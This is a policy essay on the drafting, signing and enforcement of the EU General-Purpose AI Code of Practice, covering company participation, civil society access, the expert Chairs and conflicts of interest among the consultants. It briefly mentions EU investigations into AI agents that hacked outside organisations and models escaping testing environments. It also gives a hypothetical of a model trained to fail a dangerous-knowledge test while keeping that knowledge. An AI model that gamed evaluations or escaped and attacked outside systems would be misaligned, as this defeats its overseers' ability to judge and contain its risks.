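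Before Meta's decision, the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*. This allowed xAI to sign only the safety chapter. The illustration can account for this by treating the chapters separately. Suppose C's €3 million consists of €2 million for proving compliance on safety and €1 million for transparency and copyright. If each part of the Code costs €2 million, C will reject the whole package but sign the safety part alone.

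Letting companies opt out of individual chapters allows the drafters to keep a demanding copyright chapter without losing a company's signature on the safety chapter. But companies can then sign only the chapters that suit them and still call themselves signatories.

Meta refused to sign even with this option. Perhaps signing any chapter would have cost it more than the alternative, or perhaps cost was not the main reason. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that US companies refused partly to show support for their government, which opposed European digital regulation. Nobody has published the companies' real costs, so the illustration could be adjusted afterwards to fit almost any pattern of signatures.

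Meta's response to another code is a somewhat better test, because it involves the same company under a different text. In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign the EU code on marking AI-generated content. Its policy chief for Europe wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) that Meta had been working on labelling since February 2024, so the code probably required less new work. Refusing would also have been awkward, since companies that use other methods must satisfy separate authorities in different member states, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Both factors make a signature more likely, as the illustration predicts.

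A code that every company signs may still be weak. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House pledge on audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Three months earlier, Meta had been the last major US developer to hold out against federal review of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A pledge with only moral force is easy for companies to sign, and refusing the president at a roundtable may have looked risky.

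### What signatories have done since

The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026. By September, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories plus xAI, without giving a reason for the fall. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were all still listed, so the decline did not come from the best-known companies.

Signing has also given companies a continuing say in how the AI Office applies the Code. In February 2026 the signatories and the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, members discussed measures on model safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Discussions like these give terms such as "reasonable efforts" a practical meaning. A company that refuses to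 sign gives up this way of influencing how the Code is applied.

It is harder to establish what signatories do under the Code, and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code (Daws, 2026: *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company's description of its own compliance is useful mainly as something for a regulator to check.

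The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way, and that it sent extra questions to those with systemic-risk models. If the Office measures every company against the three chapters, refusing to sign saves a company less work than it might expect.

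Signing also does not protect a company from investigation. By October 2026 the EU was investigating two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The consequences for Meta of refusing to sign may be changing too. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Open release can exempt a provider from some of the Act's documentation duties and so make refusing easier, but the exemption would not apply if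 Muse Wonder counts as a model with systemic risk.

### Downstream companies are a separate interest

When Kaplan explained Meta's refusal, he said the Code would also "stunt European companies looking to build businesses on top of" frontier models. He pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition from 40 large businesses, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Downstream companies share some interests with providers. They want access to the best models, and costly rules might lead a provider to delay a release in Europe or raise its prices.

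Model providers and the companies that build on their models have different interests in what information is shared. The Code's documentation form indicates whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Providers must also publish contact details through which others can request information. Withholding an item may protect a provider's trade secret, but it leaves downstream companies without that information.

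The two groups can also disagree about who should test for harm. In the dispute over the third draft, civil society groups protested against leaving risk assessment solely to downstream companies. Corporate Europe Observatory described that arrangement as a long-standing aim of large technology firms. If a hundred firms build recruitment tools on one model and the provider doesn't test it for discrimination, each firm must do so, knowing less about the training data than the provider does. The firms still have to do some testing themselves, because the risk also depends on how they use the model.

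The AI Office kept downstream companies that don't develop their own models out of the provider workshops. It could have held a workshop for them, with small firms present, and asked which documentation they needed most. Some large companies both develop models and build products on other companies' models, so drafters would need to know which side of the business their comments came from.

### Competition law and agreements among rivals

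Providers could avoid these disputes by writing a code among themselves, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 is testing that limit. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development, and they want to represent subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

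The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down together for the sake of safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs argue that the companies thereby agreed to give subscribers slower progress than competition would have produced. The court will have to decide whether these statements amount to an agreement.

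The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" that rivals arrange privately. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust difficulty and asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them.

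Fear of such lawsuits may also prevent useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to a 2025 safety evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models, and cited an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hinder deeper work on unreleased ones. That is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors.

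Clearer rules might reduce that fear. In February 2026, US regulators asked for comments on collaboration between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, called for safe harbours, which would let companies share defined kinds of safety and security work without antitrust risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* page describes a panel on whether safety cooperation fits existing law or needs clearer guidance.

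EU law also prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. The Code is less likely to breach this rule than a private pact, because a public body organised the drafting, independent experts wrote the text, and each company decides separately whether to sign. Each signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code doesn't commit rivals to a shared rule about when to hold back a model. Companies would face less legal risk from such a rule in a future code if a public authority set it than if they agreed it among themselves.

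Even under public supervision, competitors in a closed workshop could break the law by exchanging release dates or prices, so officials should attend, keep the discussion to the proposed measures, and record what the companies say.

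## What can civil society, rightsholders and affected people add, and what stood in their way?

Companies hear regularly from their customers but have less reason to listen to a teenager whose face appears in a fake sexual image, or to a translator whose books went into the training data. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations that recommend consulting such people. The organisations expected consultation to help developers anticipate risks and to give affected communities more power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten, and found that commercial aims such as value for customers mostly determined whom companies consulted.

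About three-quarters of the survey's respondents came from a platform that pays people to take part in research, so the results may not hold for the largest developers. But the results suggest that drafters can't count on providers to pass on what affected people know.

### Evidence about harms, rights and creative work

In March 2025, rights, child-protection, safety and writers' groups jointly protested that the third draft had made it optional to assess several risks, including discrimination, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. Their letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), explained that if a provider chose not to assess a risk, outside evaluators would have no mandate to examine it, and the provider could tell downstream companies that it owed them no information about it.

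Defenders of the draft argued that it followed safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the Chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Anyone can check that claim against the published frameworks, so its value does not depend on how many people the signatories represent.

The signatories quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, which had described several of these harms as well established. The groups added pressure on the drafters to act on what scientists already knew.

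The signatories also argued that the AI Act counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic. Some people had defended the draft by saying that a systemic risk must result from the unusually strong capabilities of the most advanced models, which would exclude many harms that weaker models also cause. Each position has some support in the definition, since the European Commission also describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter therefore makes a good case against leaving out fundamental rights altogether, but a weaker one for requiring every provider to assess every such harm.

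Rightsholders know how their work circulates, so they can spot problems that a model developer could easily overlook. The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA), for example, objected to the Code's reliance on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to leave alone. News agencies sell their reports to newspapers and broadcasters, which publish them on their own sites. An agency's own robots.txt file can't protect those copies.

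COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the draft's opt-out measures covered only material that providers gathered by crawling the web, so they would not apply if a provider obtained the same book in another way. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that authors need a list of the titles used in training to file complaints and to check whether companies respected their opt-outs.

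### Where their priorities diverge

CAIDP, a rights group, used its comments on the third draft mainly to defend fundamental rights. It said that treating discrimination, privacy and threats to democracy as optional risks was "unacceptable" and contradicted Article 56(4), the paragraph that mentions affected persons. It also asked the Chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout the draft.

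Safety organisations were more concerned about who could read the companies' risk documents. At the closing event on 3 July 2025, participants learned that the Code would lose its provisions on public transparency because the organisers saw no legal basis for them. CeSIA, SaferAI, The Future Society and others objected the next day in a joint letter (European Writers' Council, *Code of Practice*, 2025). They wanted companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, or at least to release them on request. They argued that people exposed to a risk they never accepted should be able to see how a company handles it, and that publication would take little extra work because companies must already write these documents for the AI Office.

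That estimate leaves out trade secrets and any details that might help an attacker. The signatories also relied on Article 95 of the Act, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, not the codes of practice in Article 56. Drafters should examine a non-profit's legal claims as carefully as a company's cost estimates.

EANA was mainly concerned with control over news content. It objected that the Chairs had removed a clear duty to publish copyright policies and had done too little to keep pirate sites out of training data.

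CAIDP, the safety groups and EANA all wanted companies to disclose more, so the European Writers' Council could sign the safety groups' letter. But a novelist can't use a safety report to find out whose books a company copied, and a copyright policy is no use to safety researchers assessing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. If the drafters have time to strengthen only one of these documents, the groups will compete over which one.

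Their interests can also conflict directly. A news agency that can't rely on robots.txt might prefer an opt-out notice inside each photograph or article. But WITNESS, a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, urged the Commission in March to avoid any such method that could compromise privacy, as it recalled in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It was particularly concerned about C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, which wasn't designed to manage copyright. Information about a video's origin can help an editor verify it but also expose the person who filmed it.

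### How the format weakened their influence

Short deadlines were hardest on small organisations. A large company can give the copyright chapter to one lawyer and the safety chapter to another. Many non-profits relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Within a few weeks, they had to read each draft, consult their members and write comments, while also attending meetings. They probably had to choose between commenting briefly on many measures and commenting in detail on a few. The European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about a "rushed procedure".

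Participants also had to apply for one of the few speaking slots before they had seen the document under discussion, so they did not yet know which measure they most needed to talk about.

Participants had no chat or open microphone, so they usually had to use the feedback form to correct a mistaken claim. The Chairs then received the correction along with hundreds of other submissions, and the people who had heard the claim would not see the correction. Providers, however, could return to the point in their own workshops.

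Small groups can make up for a lack of staff by dividing the work with allies, but they have to find those allies first. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Allies were especially valuable because the AI Office chose questions largely by vote count.

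The Commission holds a list of all participants, according to a researcher's 2026 correspondence with it on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. The AI Office could have asked participants at the start for permission to share their names. Organisations that already knew each other could still coordinate, and six of the first ten signatories of the July letter had also signed the March letter. A small association with no contacts in Brussels would have found coordinating much harder.

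### Did civil society have its own workshop?

MediaLaws reports that the organisers never invited civil society to a dedicated workshop. But Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression group that took part in the drafting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was one "at the end". At that point, she said, the organisers "told us there would only be minor changes possible".

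The Commission's documents support her account but do not confirm it. When the third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, the Commission announced that the Chairs "plan to invite" civil society organisations to additional workshops. A version of the European AI Office's timeline saved on 29 March lists workshops for providers but none for civil society.

The correspondence on AsktheEU mentions minutes of five workshops but does not name the groups that attended. All five could have been provider workshops, because the timeline lists the March one as the fourth and another followed in July.

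One civil society workshop probably took place between 11 March and 30 April, the day Corporate Europe Observatory published its report. The Commission had announced such a meeting and a named participant described it, whereas MediaLaws gives no evidence for its claim. The organisers seem to have held no such workshop during the first two drafting rounds, when the Chairs were still working out the Code's structure and list of risks. By the third draft, civil society groups could ask for better wording but had little chance of changing the Code's approach.

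The Commission organised its next AI code, on marking AI-generated content, differently. It brought providers and civil society together in the opening workshops in November 2025, according to its *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). There, a non-profit can hear a company's objection and answer it before the Chairs settle on a text.

### Whether to stay or leave

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the discussions on 2 April 2025. It blamed missing safeguards for the right to information and the tech industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, as De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU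 AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. He added that the organisation would not play the "useful idiots".

Reporters Without Borders had called for rules on this subject a year earlier, in *AI and the Right to Information* (2024). It left three days after the deadline for written comments on the third draft, so it gave up few chances to influence the text.

Others faced the same choice and stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result. But the same person feared that the minimum requirements would fall further if nobody was there to defend them.

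Leaving puts pressure on organisers only if they need the group that leaves. The Commission wanted providers' signatures but did not need any particular non-profit, so one departure among nearly 400 organisations brought publicity but changed little else. A joint walkout by rights groups, safety groups and rightsholders would have embarrassed the Commission more, but they had different priorities and would have had to agree on demands.

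Many groups stayed in the process and protested in public. On 21 March, European federations of journalists, translators and writers called the Code's direction "toxic" and "industry-friendly" in a letter to the Commission, according to NUNS's *Not fit for purpose*. Major copyright holders said the draft's standards were so low that it gave them "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights, as Fortune (2025) reported. The European Writers' Council kept taking part after its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) described creators and civil society as "systematically pushed aside".

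Public protest of this kind makes it harder for officials to present participation as approval. The Commission's total of more than 1,400 participants does not separate supporters of the Code from opponents.

### Groups that judged the final Code more favourably

WITNESS called the final text "welcome and more balanced" than the earlier drafts. It was pleased that the Code now covered threats to human rights and democratic integrity, but still thought the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests. It also praised the Code for requiring detailed, publicly accessible documentation, but the Code only encourages providers to consider publishing the documentation they must give to regulators and downstream companies.

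Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* is even more positive. The organisation took part in all four working groups, found most of its recommendations in the final text and called the drafters' efforts to respond to feedback "impressive". Large technology companies helped found Partnership on AI and belong to it alongside non-profits, so its recommendations may have met less resistance from providers than a campaign group's would have. Others had also pressed for some of the same changes. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

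The safety groups' July letter had a similarly uncertain effect. Partnership on AI notes that the final Code covers the release of summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, and asks for more detail on when companies should publish them. The signatories had wanted the full documents published. The Chairs may have kept the summaries because of the letter, or may have planned to all along.

### Whom do these organisations represent?

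Nobody elected the groups that took part. The European Writers' Council at least has authors' associations as members, but many research and campaign groups have only donors. Much of the money for AI safety work has come from a few philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology, such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Donors' interests can therefore affect how many people work on catastrophic risks and how many on discrimination. Signature lists can also exaggerate a campaign's breadth. One academic signed the March and July letters in her own name and also heads an organisation that signed both.

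This objection is serious, but it does not apply equally to everything a group submits. Whether EANA is right about robots.txt does not depend on who funds it, and the Chairs could check the point by asking a news agency how it distributes its work. Representation matters more when a group asks the drafters to put one harm ahead of another, because the group is then speaking for people who may disagree. The Transparency Register already collects non-profits' main sources of funding, and the AI Office could have published that information beside each submission. For trade associations, it could also have named the companies that fund them.

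In Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, a letter published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 40 signatories also described funding as one of the obstacles. They asked for dedicated funds to help civil society take part. Public money would let smaller groups follow a long drafting process, but a group that depends on the Commission for money may hesitate to criticise it. An independent body could reduce that risk by paying participants fixed amounts for their time.

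People outside Europe had some access. Partnership on AI is based in San Francisco, and an academic at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the March letter as a participant in the drafting. But the admission rules favoured experts over community groups abroad. Signatories of the Paris letter, including organisations from Brazil and Nigeria, wanted organisers to look beyond the best-established groups and make their selection public.

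Taking part was harder still for people with neither an organisation nor recognised expertise. MediaLaws argues that the tight schedule also penalised disabled people, single mothers and others who could not spend a full working day on the drafts. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the work was unpaid and demanding.

The Paris letter also proposed a duty to respond to contributions. This would help people with the least access more than another large meeting would. The Chairs could group similar comments and publish one answer to each group, explaining why they had accepted or rejected the suggestion. A person with a good objection but no contacts could then see whether the Chairs had understood it.

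### Consulting randomly chosen citizens

Organisers can also reach people who do not belong to an organisation by sending invitations at random. They then select a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education, and pay its members for their time. The members hear from experts who disagree with each other, discuss the question and make recommendations. They have no employer or donor to satisfy, and the group can include people who would never have applied.

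Governments and companies have tried related methods on AI. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss AI. A similar panel would have fitted into the Code's drafting period, although the Belgian participants discussed AI policy in general and did not have to agree on the wording of a code.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. This suggests that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. But the participants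 voted online without deliberating together, and their influence still depended on Anthropic's researchers, who edited their statements before training the model.

Random selection is also a poor way to find people with rare experiences. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of having no member on a purely random panel of 60. Victims of image abuse or literary translators could easily be missing, so a panel would still need to hear from the organisations that work with them.

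A panel would be most useful on questions of value that expertise can't settle, such as how much risk the public should accept from a new model, or which safety information companies should have to publish. No group involved in the drafting could speak for the wider public on either question. The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so it could put these questions to a panel before anyone starts writing the next version.

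## Why let independent experts write the text?

The AI Office appointed 13 outsiders to turn hundreds of conflicting comments into one document, rather than giving the drafting to its own staff or to a committee of companies and non-profits. This had clear advantages for a technical text, but it left a few unelected people to make choices that technical knowledge alone could not settle.

### What the Chairs had to do, and how the AI Office chose them

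In its July 2024 call, the European AI Office asked the Chairs to synthesise submissions, moderate the working groups' discussions and draft the text. One Chair would also coordinate the four groups and consolidate their drafts. Academics and "other independent experts" could volunteer for the role, and the AI Office would choose among them based on their expertise, independence and ability to do the job.

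The Chairs later described the criteria more fully in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), where they wrote that independence included having no financial interests and that the AI Office had also sought a mix of genders and regions. Shares in an AI company clearly count as a financial interest, but a research grant from the company, free access to its models or the prospect of a job there is harder to classify.

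| Working group | Chairs | Vice-Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Assessment of systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures against those risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Internal governance of providers | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

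The 13 experts came from the EU, the United States and Canada, as Kroet reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who moved to Stanford University, where Bommasani also works. Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, was responsible for the copyright measures.

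### The case for expert drafting

Technical knowledge matters most when a company could follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the Code required every model to score below 20% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. A provider could train its model to fail the test while leaving the dangerous knowledge intact. Someone who has built such tests would probably notice this loophole at once. To prevent such loopholes, Oliver and colleagues adopted the drafting principle that measures should be hard to circumvent and should avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", which stand in for what the drafters care about.

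Experts without a stake in the result can also judge a claim on its merits. A provider's employee who drafted a testing requirement would be setting their own employer's costs. A campaigner who drafted it would have to answer to members or donors for every concession. A Chair could accept or reject a company's point about feasibility without either problem. But the Chairs still had a reason to want companies to sign, because their months of unpaid work would have achieved little if none had.

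The Code also needed consistent wording because many of its commitments depend on each other. For example, a provider has to compare its risk analysis with its criteria for acceptable risk. If companies had written the criteria and safety groups had written the rules for the analysis, the two might not have matched. The criteria might have described what a model can do, while the analysis produced estimates of how likely it was to cause harm.

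A small team can fix such mismatches more easily than a large committee, but it still needs time. In March 2025, more than five months after their appointment, the Chairs admitted that the third draft was not yet as clear and coherent as they expected the final text to be.

### What to do when 300 comments conflict

An example shows how much the Chairs had to decide. Suppose 300 participants comment on a measure that would require outside experts to test a model before its release. 130 want to delete the measure, 100 want to make it stricter, and 70 want to keep it but exempt small companies. Ninety of the 130 opponents copied their comment from the same trade association.

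| How the drafters weigh the comments | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the largest group | Delete the measure (130 comments) |
| Ask whether most participants want some version of it | Keep it (170 of 300) |
| Count copied comments once, then follow the largest group | Make it stricter (100, against 70 and 41) |

All three methods are defensible, but they give different results, and none of them measures whether outside testers would find dangers that a company had missed. The AI Office was therefore right not to make the Chairs count votes. But drafters who judge arguments instead of counting them need to explain their judgements. Otherwise, a participant whose argument is rejected can't tell whether the drafters considered it.

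The Chairs did publish a test for measures, which they called proportionality. A measure had to be suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome in relation to it. In the example, evidence could show whether outside testing finds hidden dangers, whether a cheaper method would find them too, and what the testing costs. But the Chairs had to use their own judgement about how much a company should have to spend to make a disaster slightly less likely, because evidence could not settle that.

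Their public account of how they reached such judgements is brief. Oliver and colleagues reported 336 submissions on the second draft and wrote that the feedback led to "substantial changes". They had also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. With the third draft, they published answers to common questions and an explainer on parts of the text. But in their opening statement they did not explain why one group's comments prevailed over another's on any particular measure. For instance, they wrote that sharper reporting commitments had replaced the key performance indicators, but did not explain why the Chairs thought this was better.

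The Commission may also be unable to correct individual choices the Chairs made. An MEP complained that the AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models use, while the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only assess whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The MEP then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. If the Commission is right about its powers, it has to accept a flawed measure along with the rest of the text, reject the whole Code, or wait for a revision.

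### Objections to the choice of experts

In September 2024, about a week before the AI Office named the Chairs, MEPs Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak asked the Commission how it was choosing the Chairs and how they could produce an adequate Code in so little time. The three MEPs came from the centre-right, liberal and Green groups, so the concern crossed party lines. They also questioned the international expertise of the working groups' leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission had not replied by the day it announced the names.

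The MEPs were right to worry about time, since the Code appeared ten weeks after the legal deadline. The published criteria partly answer their question about selection but don't show why the AI Office preferred these 13 people to other applicants. Publishing a short reason for each appointment would have helped.

Lawyers who advise technology companies called the group "academically skewed" in a commentary for IAPP and feared that it would neglect practical experience. The selection rules made such a skew likely. The AI Office wanted people without financial interests, which excluded most of those who build commercial models. It also did not pay the experts, which favoured people whose employers let them spend time on public work.

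But the drafters could get practical knowledge in other ways. The Chairs heard from companies in workshops and in writing, and could ask an engineer whether a measure would work without letting the engineer write it. The lawyers had asked the Chairs to give particular consideration to contributions with a practical background, which the Chairs could do without a different group of experts. The lawyers' objection is stronger on enforcement. Regulators must use the Code too, and a researcher who designs good tests may never have had to prove that a company broke a rule.

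Much of the relevant expertise is outside Europe, so it made sense to include Americans and Canadians even though the group was writing detail for an EU law. Limiting the job to EU citizens would have excluded Bengio. None of the Chairs answered to voters, whatever their nationality. Knowledge of EU law matters more than nationality, especially on copyright, where the duties depend on an EU directive. The AI Office met that need by giving the copyright measures to a German law professor.

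Academics may also lack experience of writing technical standards, in which each requirement must be precise enough for an auditor to check. But recruiting from standards bodies would bring its own bias. Only 9% of the members of JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards, come from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). A non-profit has also complained that the European standards bodies need not disclose who works on a standard and do not publish minutes of their meetings (European Ombudsman, *Annual Report 2025*). In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness in this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Chairs' names, by contrast, were public from the start. An experienced standards editor could have helped the Chairs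 make the wording precise without deciding what the Code should require.

The most difficult objection is that scientists' views about which risks matter depend partly on their values. One of the Chairs' principles was that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". This is a reasonable rule, but no experiment can prove it right. Someone else might put known harms first, because people are already suffering from them, and wait for better evidence before acting on disasters that have never happened.

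The third draft treated discrimination and non-consensual sexual images as optional risks, and the dispute over that choice shows the same problem. The drafters knew the evidence, since Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, which the critics quoted. They disagreed with the critics about whether these harms belonged on a compulsory list for the most advanced models. The answer depends partly on how one reads the AI Act and partly on what one thinks the Code is for.

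The Chairs were only partly responsible for that list, because the call had told the working group to start from a proposal by the AI Office. A broader range of experts, with more people who study discrimination or child protection, might have revised it differently. But no group of 13 could be neutral between harms. The drafters can limit the problem by publicly stating what the evidence shows about each risk and, separately, the value judgement they made in ranking it. Elected politicians and the public could then challenge the ranking without having to dispute the science.

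### Independence in practice: Peukert's list of meetings

A Chair who owns no shares in any AI company may still hear much more from companies than from anyone else. Outsiders can check whether this was true of Peukert, because Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date, place, participants and subject of the meetings he held about the Code outside the Commission's own events.

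The list has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025, including lectures and conference talks. At least nine were meetings between Peukert and companies that develop AI models: OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Midjourney. At least five were with rightsholders or their associations: the photo agency Getty Images, the German news agency dpa (twice), a confederation of music publishers and the academic publishers' group STM. He also met copyright scholars, trade associations and Open Future, a non-profit. Model developers had the most meetings of any group, but rightsholders, their main opponents on copyright, also had direct access to him.

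Written comments on the second draft were due on 15 January 2025, and Peukert discussed that draft with OpenAI the next day. Over the following five weeks he discussed it with Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as with Getty Images and dpa. After the deadline for the third draft, he spoke to OpenAI and dpa in April and to STM in May. Anyone who got a meeting could therefore add to their case after other participants had run out of time. This would have been easiest for large organisations with lawyers available.

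In the last week of June, Peukert discussed the "final version" with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland, while rightsholders were still waiting to see the revised copyright wording. The list includes no model developers in June, so it doesn't support the allegation by Nemitz and Oueslati that leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. It can't disprove the allegation either, since the companies could have received the text from the Commission or discussed it with someone else.

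The entries do not record what anyone asked for. An entry such as "Discussed 2nd draft" could describe a request to delete a measure or a question about a footnote. For the next code, the AI Office could require a single register for all the Chairs and ask each visitor to attach a one-page summary of its requests. Other participants could then respond to a visitor's claims while the Chairs were still considering them. The summary could leave out confidential technical details.

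### The consultants behind the Chairs

The Chairs had help from a contractor. In July 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the drafting. The AI Office's call, published four weeks later, described a smaller role, with a contractor giving the Chairs logistical support. The contract went to a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS).

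People who had dealt with the consortium told Corporate Europe Observatory that it managed relations with participants, handled external communications and prepared meetings, including collecting questions. Its reported role in summarising written comments matters most, because a consultant who condenses 80 detailed objections into "mixed views" can weaken them without changing the Code's text. The industry lawyers had warned in their IAPP commentary that it would be problematic for consultants to screen comments and draw conclusions from them. Campaigners who opposed the lawyers on almost everything else agreed with them on this.

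The three organisations had different kinds of ties to model providers. Wavestone won a Microsoft Partner of the Year award in late 2024, when it was already supporting the AI Office, and had also worked with Google Cloud. Intellera's tie came through Accenture, which bought it in April 2024 and called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members, which included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year for benefits such as input on its research priorities.

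Wavestone's commercial interest has since become clearer. In July 2026, the firm announced that it had supported more than 60 major clients with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and expected AI to bring in a quarter of its revenue by the end of its financial year (Wavestone, 2026). But it could benefit from strict rules as well as weak ones, because it also reportedly advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and demanding rules create more work for such advisers.

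A business tie is not necessarily a conflict of interest. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the Commission spends its budget, the Commission should reject a contractor with a conflicting interest that "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" impartially. A risk is enough, without proof that the contractor distorted anything, but the size of the risk depends on the work. A firm that does business with Microsoft could do little to help it by booking video calls, but could leave out its critics when summarising comments.

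The published evidence establishes the ties but not a conflict of interest in this legal sense. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or made its own checks. The Commission had asked bidders to state any conflict of interest, so it should have their answers on file. The Commission had not replied to the campaigners' questions by early June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

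Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl then announced that they would complain to the European Ombudsman on 4 June. As Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the two groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected both consultancies.

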